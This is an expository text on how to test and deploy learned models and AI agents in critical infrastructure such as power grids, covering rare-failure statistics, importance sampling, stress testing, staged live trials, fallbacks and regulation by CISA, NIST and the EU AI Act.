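In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Showing that self-driving cars are at least as safe would take

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are common enough that a few million miles could be sufficient. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

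By June 2026 Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had come close to the first figure, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It had driven 170.7 million by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Most of this evidence therefore came from carrying passengers, after the decision to release the cars.

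Waymo's total mileage does not satisfy Kalra and Paddock's test, because it is not a count of miles without a death. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on them. The evidence on more common crashes is strong. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58.

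An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a smaller but still large advantage. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' rate. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

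Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets in cities with little snow. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered the same closed construction area on a California freeway on 5 November. Six days later, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and to corrections by Waymo. There were no injuries or collisions, so even a complete count of freeway crashes would not have included these errors.

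The 275-million-mile calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, as Strigini points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system safety mailing list. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few to draw firm conclusions about each version. An infrastructure operator has the same problem whenever a supplier updates a model. It also has far less experience to draw on, because a grid has one control room rather than thousands of cars.

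### Testing where failures are likely

Suppose a learned solver works well except in a narrow band of very high load. Load falls in that band during one hour in 10,000, and the solver fails in 20% of those high-load hours. A test of 10,000 random hours would contain 0.2 failures on average, so about 82% of such tests would find none.

If testers instead run 1,000 cases inside the band, they will find about 200 failures. Multiplying the share that failed by how often the band occurs gives the overall rate:

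0.20 × 1/10,000 = 0.00002

or 2 in 100,000. Finding 200 failures in random hours would have taken about ten million tests.

This method is called importance sampling. In its general form, testers draw cases from a distribution q that favours dangerous conditions, instead of the natural distribution p. They then correct for the difference:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the cases that failed

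In the example, the band is 10,000 times as common in the tests as in reality, so each failure counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

The rate of 2 in 100,000 leaves out any failures at ordinary loads, so testers still need to sample those loads. By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure would only put the failure rate there below 3 in 10,000, a limit 15 times the rate they found from the band. Lowering that limit to 2 in 100,000 would take 150,000 tests without a failure.

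Estimating the overall failure rate also requires knowing how often loads fall in the band. With 1,000 tests inside the band, testers can put the failure rate there between about 17.5% and 22.5%. But ten years of hourly records would contain only about nine hours in the band, and the long-run average could be anywhere from 4 to 17 hours per decade. The overall failure rate could therefore be between about 1 and 4 in 100,000. If all nine hours came from two cold evenings, even that range is too narrow. If electric heating later makes such loads ten times as common, the overall rate rises to 2 in 10,000 even if the solver stays the same.

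Aircraft designers have worked on this problem for decades. A collision avoidance system tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that designers test these systems with an encounter model, which generates realistic pairs of flight paths. They count a near collision when two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. If that happens in one encounter in a billion, designers would need to run billions of random simulations, so they use importance sampling instead.

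US designers fitted their encounter models to nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. The models include how quantities vary together, such as how higher aircraft tend to fly faster. A power grid model would similarly have to link load, temperature and wind, or it would generate heatwaves with winter heating demand. For new kinds of aircraft without data, designers have to rely on expert judgement.

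Choosing q is difficult too. If q almost never produces some of the conditions that cause failures, the estimated failure rate will usually be too low, and testers won't be able to tell from the results. To choose q with the cross-entropy method, testers simulate a batch of cases, find those that came closest to failing, shift q towards them and repeat.

Past accidents are another source of dangerous cases. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of a driver involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. However, these cases all come from human mistakes, and a self-driving system may also fail where people rarely do. The construction closures may be an example.

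### Searching for the most likely failure

Importance sampling works best when testers already have some idea of where a model fails. In search-based testing, a program looks for the failures.

Testers start by defining failure. For a grid agent, failure might mean any loss of supply, or any line that stays above 120% of its rating for ten minutes. The definition also has to include dangerous behaviour that happens to cause no damage, such as a vehicle driving into a closed road.

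They then limit the search to physically possible conditions by setting the probability of each event given what has already happened. For example, demand cannot double in five minutes, but two lines on the same towers can easily fail together. Without such limits, the search would soon turn up obvious failures, such as the grid failing when every line is out.

Next, the program searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. One method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning. The program chooses a disturbance at each step, receives a penalty of −log(probability) for each one, and receives a large reward if the system fails. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing sequence with the smallest total penalty is the most likely one.

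Suppose an agent fails in two situations. In one, three unrelated lines fail within an hour, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the sequence has a probability of 1 in a billion. In the other, a single line fails, also with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and wind power then drops sharply, which has a probability of 1 in 50 after the line failure. The probability of this sequence is 1 in 50,000. A successful search returns the second sequence, because engineers have far more reason to fix that failure.

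Finally, testers replay the failure in a more accurate simulator. A search may need many thousands of runs, so it often uses a fast, approximate simulator, and the failure may come from an error in the approximation. For a grid, the replay could also model voltages and protective relays. If the agent still fails, testers can use importance sampling around the sequence that led to the failure to estimate how often such failures would occur.

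The better simulator also needs checking against reality. The developers of ACAS Xa, a newer collision avoidance system, flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft. They used the data to validate and update their simulation tools, and found several performance problems. Even if all 279 encounters had gone perfectly, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of only about 1 in 93 for the failure rate. A few hundred real tests are therefore much more useful for checking a simulator than for proving that failures are rare.

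*TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator designed to expose unknown dangers and estimate crash rates. Its developers used it to test the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source self-driving system, in about 6,000 episodes that took 936 hours of running time. The simulated vehicle crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 240 miles. That is about 2,000 times the human rate, which the paper gives as 1.86 crashes per million miles.

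That ratio is probably somewhat too high. The human figure is close to Kalra and Paddock's rate for reported crashes, and they cite an estimate that 60% of crashes may go unreported. Doubling the human rate to allow for this still leaves a ratio of about 1,000. But the test gave the software perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so it left out crashes caused by sensor errors. Whether real cars would crash at the simulated rate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

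If a search finds no failure, testers cannot apply the rule of three, because the search program did not choose its cases at random. The system may be safe, but a poor search could give the same result. Testers can check the search by planting a known weakness in the system and seeing whether the search finds it. Ruling out every failure in a stated set of conditions requires formal verification, which is practical only for small models.

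### Accidents and attacks

The probabilities in these methods describe accidental conditions, such as storms, worn sensors and unusual demand, not conditions chosen by an attacker. If a solver fails only at load levels that occur in one hour in 10,000, an attacker can wait for that hour or try to create those load levels.

For example, suppose a controller fails only when three particular sensors are wrong at the same time. If each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three are wrong in one of every million steps. If the controller takes a step every five minutes, that happens about once every ten years. But an intruder who discovers the weakness and can alter those three readings can cause the failure at any time.

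In tests by Tjhay and colleagues, the grid agent coped with most random faults but not with the trained program that altered its measurements. That program was a kind of search, and its developers made the search manageable by first narrowing the possible changes to the most promising combinations.

An agent that withstands an attack that slightly changes many sensor readings may still fail when one sensor accidentally stops working. The gradient program, which makes small deliberate changes to every measurement, altered 1.7 of the agent's choices per 1,000 steps. Even the lightest random faults, which can set a measurement to zero, altered 6.1. Training against an opponent has a similar limit because it prepares an agent mainly for the kinds of disturbance that opponent causes.

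Operators therefore need separate results for accidents and attacks. A failure rate is useful for accidents, but for attacks it is more useful to know how much access an intruder would need and which measurements to protect first. In Tjhay and colleagues' test with the gradient program, the vulnerable measurements included several power line flows and the load at one substation.

### Events outside the simulator and joint failures

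A search can only combine events that the simulator contains. In the grid competitions, Grid2Op controlled the voltages itself, so no search in that setting could have found a voltage problem like the one in Spain.

Lists of test cases have the same gap. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) tested an automated shunting locomotive in 56 simulated cases built for one task. The tests revealed significant deficiencies, including in how the software groups sensor points into objects. But the paper acknowledges that testing with specific obstacles can never be complete, and suggests using generic shapes to represent most of them. Grid testers could similarly remove any group of neighbouring components, without first deciding whether a fire, flood or software error would be the cause. This covers unforeseen causes, as long as their effect is to remove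 components.

A system can also work as designed and still not prevent an accident. In January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* says that TCAS, the established collision avoidance system, performed as intended. A search for cases where TCAS departs from its design would have missed this collision.

Testing systems one at a time can make joint failures look far too rare. Suppose the solver from the earlier example and a demand forecaster both fail in 20% of hours in the same load band, and never elsewhere. Each has an overall failure rate of 2 in 100,000. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both fail together in 4 hours out of 10 billion. But both depend on the same band, so the real figure is

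1/10,000 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.000004

or 4 in a million, which is 10,000 times higher. If they also fail in exactly the same hours, perhaps because both use the same wrong weather forecast, it rises to 2 in 100,000.

Copies of one model are especially likely to fail together. Three Waymo cars entered the same closure, for example, and several utilities that rely on the same foundation model could all make the same mistake on one hot evening.

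Aircraft designers simulate encounters between two aircraft because two reasonable decisions can conflict. If both pilots climb to avoid each other, they may still collide. The collision-avoidance system TCAS therefore lets one aircraft choose first and send the other a message such as "Do Not Climb". An infrastructure operator could look for similar conflicts by running its forecaster, solver and controller in a single simulation. Ten systems form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so the operator would have to start with systems that share data, software or exposure to the same weather.

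## Live trials, checks during operation, and regulation

A simulator contains only the events and equipment its designers put into it. To find what they left out, an operator has to test a model on real records, real equipment and finally the live system, while limiting the harm a wrong answer could do.

### Five stages between the laboratory and full use

Suppose a grid operator wants an agent to relieve overloaded lines by changing the topology. It could introduce the agent in five stages.

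| Stage | What happens | New conditions | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The agent receives recorded data from past incidents, step by step | Real sensor errors and combinations of events | Effects of the agent's actions; incidents unlike past ones |
| Hardware test | Real control equipment exchanges signals with a simulated grid | Delays, lost messages and restarts | Errors in the simulated grid |
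| Shadow mode | The agent runs on live data, and staff record its outputs without acting on them | Today's grid, late data and the natural frequency of events | Effects of the agent's actions; how staff would react |
| Advice | Dispatchers see each proposal and decide | How people use the agent | Events too fast for people |
| Limited authority | The agent carries out a few permitted actions itself | Effects of its own actions | Actions and conditions outside the limits |

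In a replay, the agent should receive the data exactly as they first arrived. If staff later filled in a reading that came ten minutes late, an agent tested on the corrected record has information that the dispatchers lacked. Real records can reveal problems that synthetic cases hide. GENCO, for example, did well on simulated data for Hydro-Québec's network but poorly on its operating records. But once the agent chooses a different action from the dispatchers, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Engineers can judge that first action with an exact power flow program. The agent is ready for the next stage if its first actions are at least as good as the dispatchers' in incidents that its developers kept out of training. This is weak evidence, because serious incidents are rare. Twelve replays without a wrong action would show only, with 95% confidence, that the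 failure rate in similar incidents is below about 22%.

In a "hardware in the loop" test, a simulator calculates how the grid would respond to the equipment's commands and returns the signals that real sensors would produce. This test matters most for fast controls. Suppose an emergency control has to act within 200 milliseconds. The model takes only 20, but the sensors and network add 110 and the controller and circuit breaker another 90, so the control acts 20 milliseconds too late. Before moving on, testers should confirm that commands arrive in time under the heaviest expected message traffic and that the equipment goes to a safe state when they cut the connection.

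CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine security agencies in seven countries, recommends the same order. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment. The guidance advises starting on purpose-built test systems, where simple tests allow quick changes, then using more realistic ones that include real hardware. It advises moving the AI system into production for further tests only after sufficient testing on these systems.

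Shadow mode reveals practical problems such as a renamed sensor or a breaker whose recorded position is wrong. It also suits a security measure that CISA recommends, because a model in shadow mode never has to send a command back to the control network. Under this measure, the control network sends data out to the AI system without giving the system standing access.

Shadow mode tests a demand forecaster almost completely, because the forecast doesn't change demand unless operators act to reduce a predicted peak. It tests a controller much less well. If the agent proposes splitting a substation and the dispatchers don't do it, the data it receives five minutes later still comes from an unsplit grid. De Jong and colleagues' neural networks copied the expert much less well once a substation was split, so months in shadow mode might test the agent almost entirely on the easier, unsplit grid.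 Staff can simulate the proposed split, but the simulation gap then affects the test again.

A shadow trial should last long enough to include the summer and winter peaks. If each day counts as one independent test, a year without a harmful proposal implies that such proposals occur on fewer than about 0.8% of days, or three days a year. Staff also need to review cases where the agent and the dispatchers disagreed. A good outcome after the dispatchers' action doesn't show that the agent's proposal was wrong, because both might have worked.

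### Advice and limited authority

When the agent starts giving advice, the operator is testing people as well as software. The advice can reduce errors on ordinary days but increase them in emergencies, when they matter most. Suppose 5% of the agent's proposals are wrong on ordinary days and dispatchers catch 60% of those. They then act wrongly in 2% of cases, compared with 3% when they work alone. In emergencies, suppose 20% of proposals are wrong and the dispatchers, short of time, catch only 20% of those. They then act wrongly in 16% of cases, compared with 10% without the agent.

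An operator could measure this in exercises by inserting proposals it knows are wrong and comparing teams with and without the agent. The agent should receive no authority of its own until teams that use it do at least as well in simulated emergencies as teams without it. CISA also warns that people who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skills to run equipment without it. Some exercises should therefore make the agent unavailable.

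AI can advise operators in several ways. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) draws on work with operators of power grids, railways and air traffic. It reports that grid engineers now look for solutions by hand and verify them by simulation. For railways, it describes an assistant that could either suggest new schedules or check the schedules people propose. Starting with an assistant that only checks seems safer, since staff still have to think of a solution themselves. At the other extreme, a highly automated system would detect problems and reschedule trains on its own, while supervisors reviewed its performance and adjusted its settings.

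Mussi and colleagues wrote that real-world examples of people and AI continually learning from each other were still limited. Live trials of controllers can also be very short. Trials of DeepThermal, a combustion controller for Chinese coal-fired power stations, lasted 60–90 minutes. A trial of that length can show that a controller works with real valves and sensors, but not how well it works when the fuel changes or a sensor ages.

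A longer trial could give the AI limited authority, starting with a few switching actions at one substation, only at moderate load and with every line in service. A separate program would block any other command and return control to the dispatchers if a measurement left its permitted range. The operator would then relax one limit at a time. If it added a second substation and raised the load limit in the same week, it couldn't tell which change had caused a new problem. The operator should base each extension on results from conditions close to the current limit, because months of operation in mild weather are weak evidence of how the AI would perform at a higher load.

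### Checks on each answer

Even a model that has passed every stage of testing will receive inputs unlike those it was tested on. A detector for unfamiliar inputs is designed to flag them before anyone uses the model's answer.

The simplest check compares each input with its range in the training data. One line of code could have rejected the heavy loads on which LUMINA failed. This check misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as high heating demand on a warm day. Developers can instead measure each input's distance from the most similar training case and flag distances above a threshold, set so that 1% of familiar cases exceed it. Disagreement between copies of the model trained with different random seeds is another warning sign.

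In earlier tests on SWaT, the water treatment testbed, most of the attack detectors set to a similar 1% threshold later flagged the majority of normal readings. Such thresholds can also miss failures, since LUMINA did very badly on a grid that looked familiar by every measure Jolotia and Pareek used. Conformal prediction doesn't solve this problem, because its intervals also depend on conditions staying similar.

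Calculating how far an answer violates the balance equations works whether or not the case resembles the training data. But the check also has to cover equipment limits. When loads exceeded the grid's maximum, GridSFM gave unusable plans, and exact power flow still converged for many of them. The equations also can't detect wrong data. If the control room's software lists an open breaker as closed, the model and the check both use the wrong grid layout, and only a comparison with measured flows would expose the error.

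CISA describes a third kind of check, used on a system that predicts maintenance needs. Staff use statistical process control to spot predicted downtimes far outside their usual range. This can catch a sudden malfunction, but it would miss a wrong prediction within that range.

### What a fallback costs

A warning is useful only if the operator has something else to use. For a learned solver, that is usually an exact program. Suppose a study has 10,000 cases, of which 500 are unfamiliar. The solver gets 100 of the unfamiliar cases wrong and 19 of the rest. A detector flags 90% of the unfamiliar cases and 2% of the familiar ones, 640 in all, and the exact program repeats them. If the detector is equally likely to flag right and wrong answers within each group, the results are:

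| | Unfamiliar cases | Familiar cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Flagged and repeated | 450 | 190 | 640 |
| Wrong answers before the check | 100 | 19 | 119 |
| Wrong answers left | 10 | about 19 | about 29 |

The detector catches about three-quarters of the errors. Most of the errors it misses are in familiar cases, which it wasn't designed to flag, so adding a check against the equations would be useful.

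About 550 of the 640 repeats were unnecessary. Their cost depends on the fallback. If the learned solver is s times as fast as the exact program and the operator repeats a share φ of the cases, the study takes

1/s + φ

of the time the exact program would need for everything, ignoring the checks themselves. GENCO's smallest version was about 28 times faster than Newton–Raphson on large grids. With φ = 0.064, the study takes 0.036 + 0.064 = 0.10 of the time, so it is still ten times faster. If half the cases need repeating, it is less than twice as fast. On grids of up to 500 buses, where GENCO was at most about twice as fast to begin with, there would be no gain at all.

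If the fallback is an engineer who spends five minutes on each flagged case, the same 640 warnings take 53 hours to check. An operator that relies on engineers therefore needs a much lower rate of false alarms, and must accept more misses or check only the cases with the most serious consequences.

During live operation, the fallback also has to finish in time. Mussi and colleagues define the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a line will disconnect 20 minutes after it becomes overloaded and changing generation takes 8 minutes, someone has to decide within 12 minutes. A dispatcher who needs 9 minutes to find and simulate a solution must receive control within the first 3. An agent that acts every five minutes would have to hand over at once, because its next step would come too late.

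A good fallback can make up for much of a model's weakness. In de Jong and colleagues' tests with new outages, the ordinary network did much better when the best expert program took over during overloads. But the expert program alone did almost as well, so most of the benefit came from the fallback.

CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and to write incident plans that include ways to bypass the AI. Keeping the old system ready costs money every year, because the operator has to license the software, supply it with current data and keep staff familiar with it.

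### When to test again

A successful trial applies to one version of a model on one version of a network.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates or retrains the model | Replays, stress tests and a shadow period |
| A crew adds a line, pump or pipe | Stress tests on the new network, before it enters service |
| The operator replaces sensors or control software | Hardware test and a shadow period |
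| The operator changes its emergency procedures | Exercises with staff |

An updated model can make new errors even if it makes fewer overall, so a better average isn't enough reason to switch to it. For example, if the old version got 40 of 10,000 stored cases wrong and the new one gets 30 wrong, with only five errors in common, the update has fixed 35 errors and introduced 25. Staff may have learned to watch for the old errors, so they need to know about the new ones before the switch. The operator should also keep the old version ready to restore. Fine-tuning on local data also counts as an update, even when the operator does it.

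A rebuilt network needs new tests even if the software is unchanged, because adding one line raised GENCO's error by up to 20 times. Operators have months to prepare for planned construction, but maintenance and faults change the topology far more often, and nobody can run a trial for each arrangement. Operators can instead keep a list of tested topologies and send every case from an unlisted one to the exact program. They can add to the list as engineers test more topologies.

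### Official guidance and law

The joint principles are guidance, so no operator has to follow them. CISA asks operators to test in stages, understand the conditions in which an AI system fails, and compare its false alarms with how often real events occur. That comparison is useful because the attack detectors' precision fell sharply at natural attack rates. The guidance also recommends keeping a person involved wherever AI actively controls equipment, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. But its section on testing gives no error rate, sample size or trial length, so two operators could both follow it and run very different tests.

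The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on more specific guidance. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note dated 7 April, outlines a planned addition to NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It lists features that could make systems more trustworthy, including monitoring for changes "outside verified regions of validity", performance that declines gradually while the system alerts supervisors, and simple backup controllers that bring a robot or vehicle to a safe state. Sheh and Stanley promise practical and measurable steps, but the note doesn't yet contain any test procedures. On the accompanying page, *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, NIST invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will comment on the work. Members could ask how an operator should verify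 a region of validity for a model as large as GENCO, which formal methods cannot yet handle.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the Act, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes critical infrastructure. For AI in regulated products, the rules start on 2 August 2028. According to the regulation, the rules were delayed because the technical standards weren't ready and member states were late setting up enforcement authorities.

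From then on, suppliers will have to test high-risk systems before anyone puts them into service. The European Commission's *Article 9* reproduces the provision, which requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents a supplier from choosing one that its product already passes. But the provisions on testing don't specify the test cases. A fault predictor that catches 82% of failures when its data is split at random might catch only 40% in a new district, so with a threshold of 50% it would pass the first test and fail the second. The Act allows tests in real-world conditions but does not require them in every case.

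Harmonised standards could settle such details, and the Act presumes that a supplier who follows them meets the matching requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. That month they published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

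Many infrastructure models may fall outside the high-risk rules. The rules cover "safety components" in the management of road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's example is a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the category a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

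The amended definition covers a component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Under the regulation, a system intended solely for automation or better performance has no safety function. An agent sold to prevent dangerous overloads would probably qualify. A learned solver sold to find cheaper generator settings is harder to classify, because its purpose is to save money but a bad answer could overload a line.

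The law and the engineering evidence also differ on which changes matter. A supplier that sells the first unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The European Union's explanation of this grace period doesn't mention retraining. A new power line doesn't change a model's design, but it may make the model much less accurate. Operators therefore need their own rules for retesting.

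### The case for acting early

The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the standards weren't ready, but *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published on 3 December, argues that waiting is also risky. It says the use of AI in US infrastructure is growing faster than the safeguards, and compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

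Their central proposal is that federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations should take established practices for introducing new technology safely and apply them now to AI in critical infrastructure. They expect AI to replace human labour gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in, and they warn that mistakes will become difficult and prohibitively expensive to correct. They argue that the rapid growth in AI investment currently gives companies the means and the incentive to pay for resilience.

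The argument is convincing for measures that don't depend on a finished standard. An operator can already keep its exact solver, train staff to work without the AI, and record every output. The argument is weaker for detailed testing rules, because a hasty rule could make a random split the official test.

Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI depends on the infrastructure it helps to run, since data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. An agent in a distant data centre could become unreachable during the blackout it is supposed to help with. Operators can test for this by cutting the connection during an exercise. CISA suggests asking suppliers whether their products can run on site without a constant internet connection.

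### Crises that no test contains

All these measures assume that engineers can anticipate what might go wrong. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that this assumption fails in the worst crises. AI systems handle uncertainty that past data or a probability model can represent, but in a crisis, failures spread between infrastructures in ways that people may understand only afterwards, if at all. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that connected systems will always produce such surprises, however advanced the AI becomes. An AI system that has no suitable rules for the conditions it meets may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically.

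This is a strong argument against treating any set of tests as complete, but it is weaker as a claim about most disasters. An event can be missing from past records and still be foreseeable, as UKERC's view of the Iberian blackout suggests. Sharma and Pursiainen also acknowledge that, in crises, stress and information overload narrow people's attention and lead to more mistakes.

They therefore recommend "bounded autonomy", with a different division of work for each task:

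| Arrangement | Human role | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | None in routine operation | Balancing load within milliseconds; stopping electrical failures from spreading |
| Human on the loop | Supervises and can override | Steady operation and predictive maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approves each action in advance | Restoring service |
| Human in command | Sets goals and limits | Unexpected crises and disaster recovery |

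The scheme is difficult to apply to events that are both fast and unprecedented. In the table, unprecedented events are left to human command, but the cascade in Spain lasted about 90 seconds, too short for people to set new goals. Any response in that time has to be automatic, with its limits set beforehand, which favours simple equipment with known behaviour over a learned agent. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that discusses putting non-AI safety functions around equipment controlled by AI.

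Limits of this kind are the best answer to the argument that some crises can't be foreseen, because they restrict the damage even when nobody predicted the cause. Suppose a grid can withstand the sudden loss of 1,000 megawatts, and a separate device prevents a battery controller from changing the battery's output by more than 50 megawatts. Whether the controller's mistakes come from a broken sensor, an intruder or an event nobody has imagined, they can't create an imbalance larger than 50 megawatts, which is far less than the loss the grid can withstand.

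If 20 batteries use copies of the same controller, one shared mistake could change their combined output by 1,000 megawatts, so the operator has to apply the limit to all of them together. The limit should also be tighter when lines fail, because a change of 50 megawatts may be harmless on an intact grid but cause voltage problems in an area that has lost most of its lines. A limit on a controller's actions doesn't help when the controller fails to act, so protective relays have to be able to disconnect an overloaded line without the controller.
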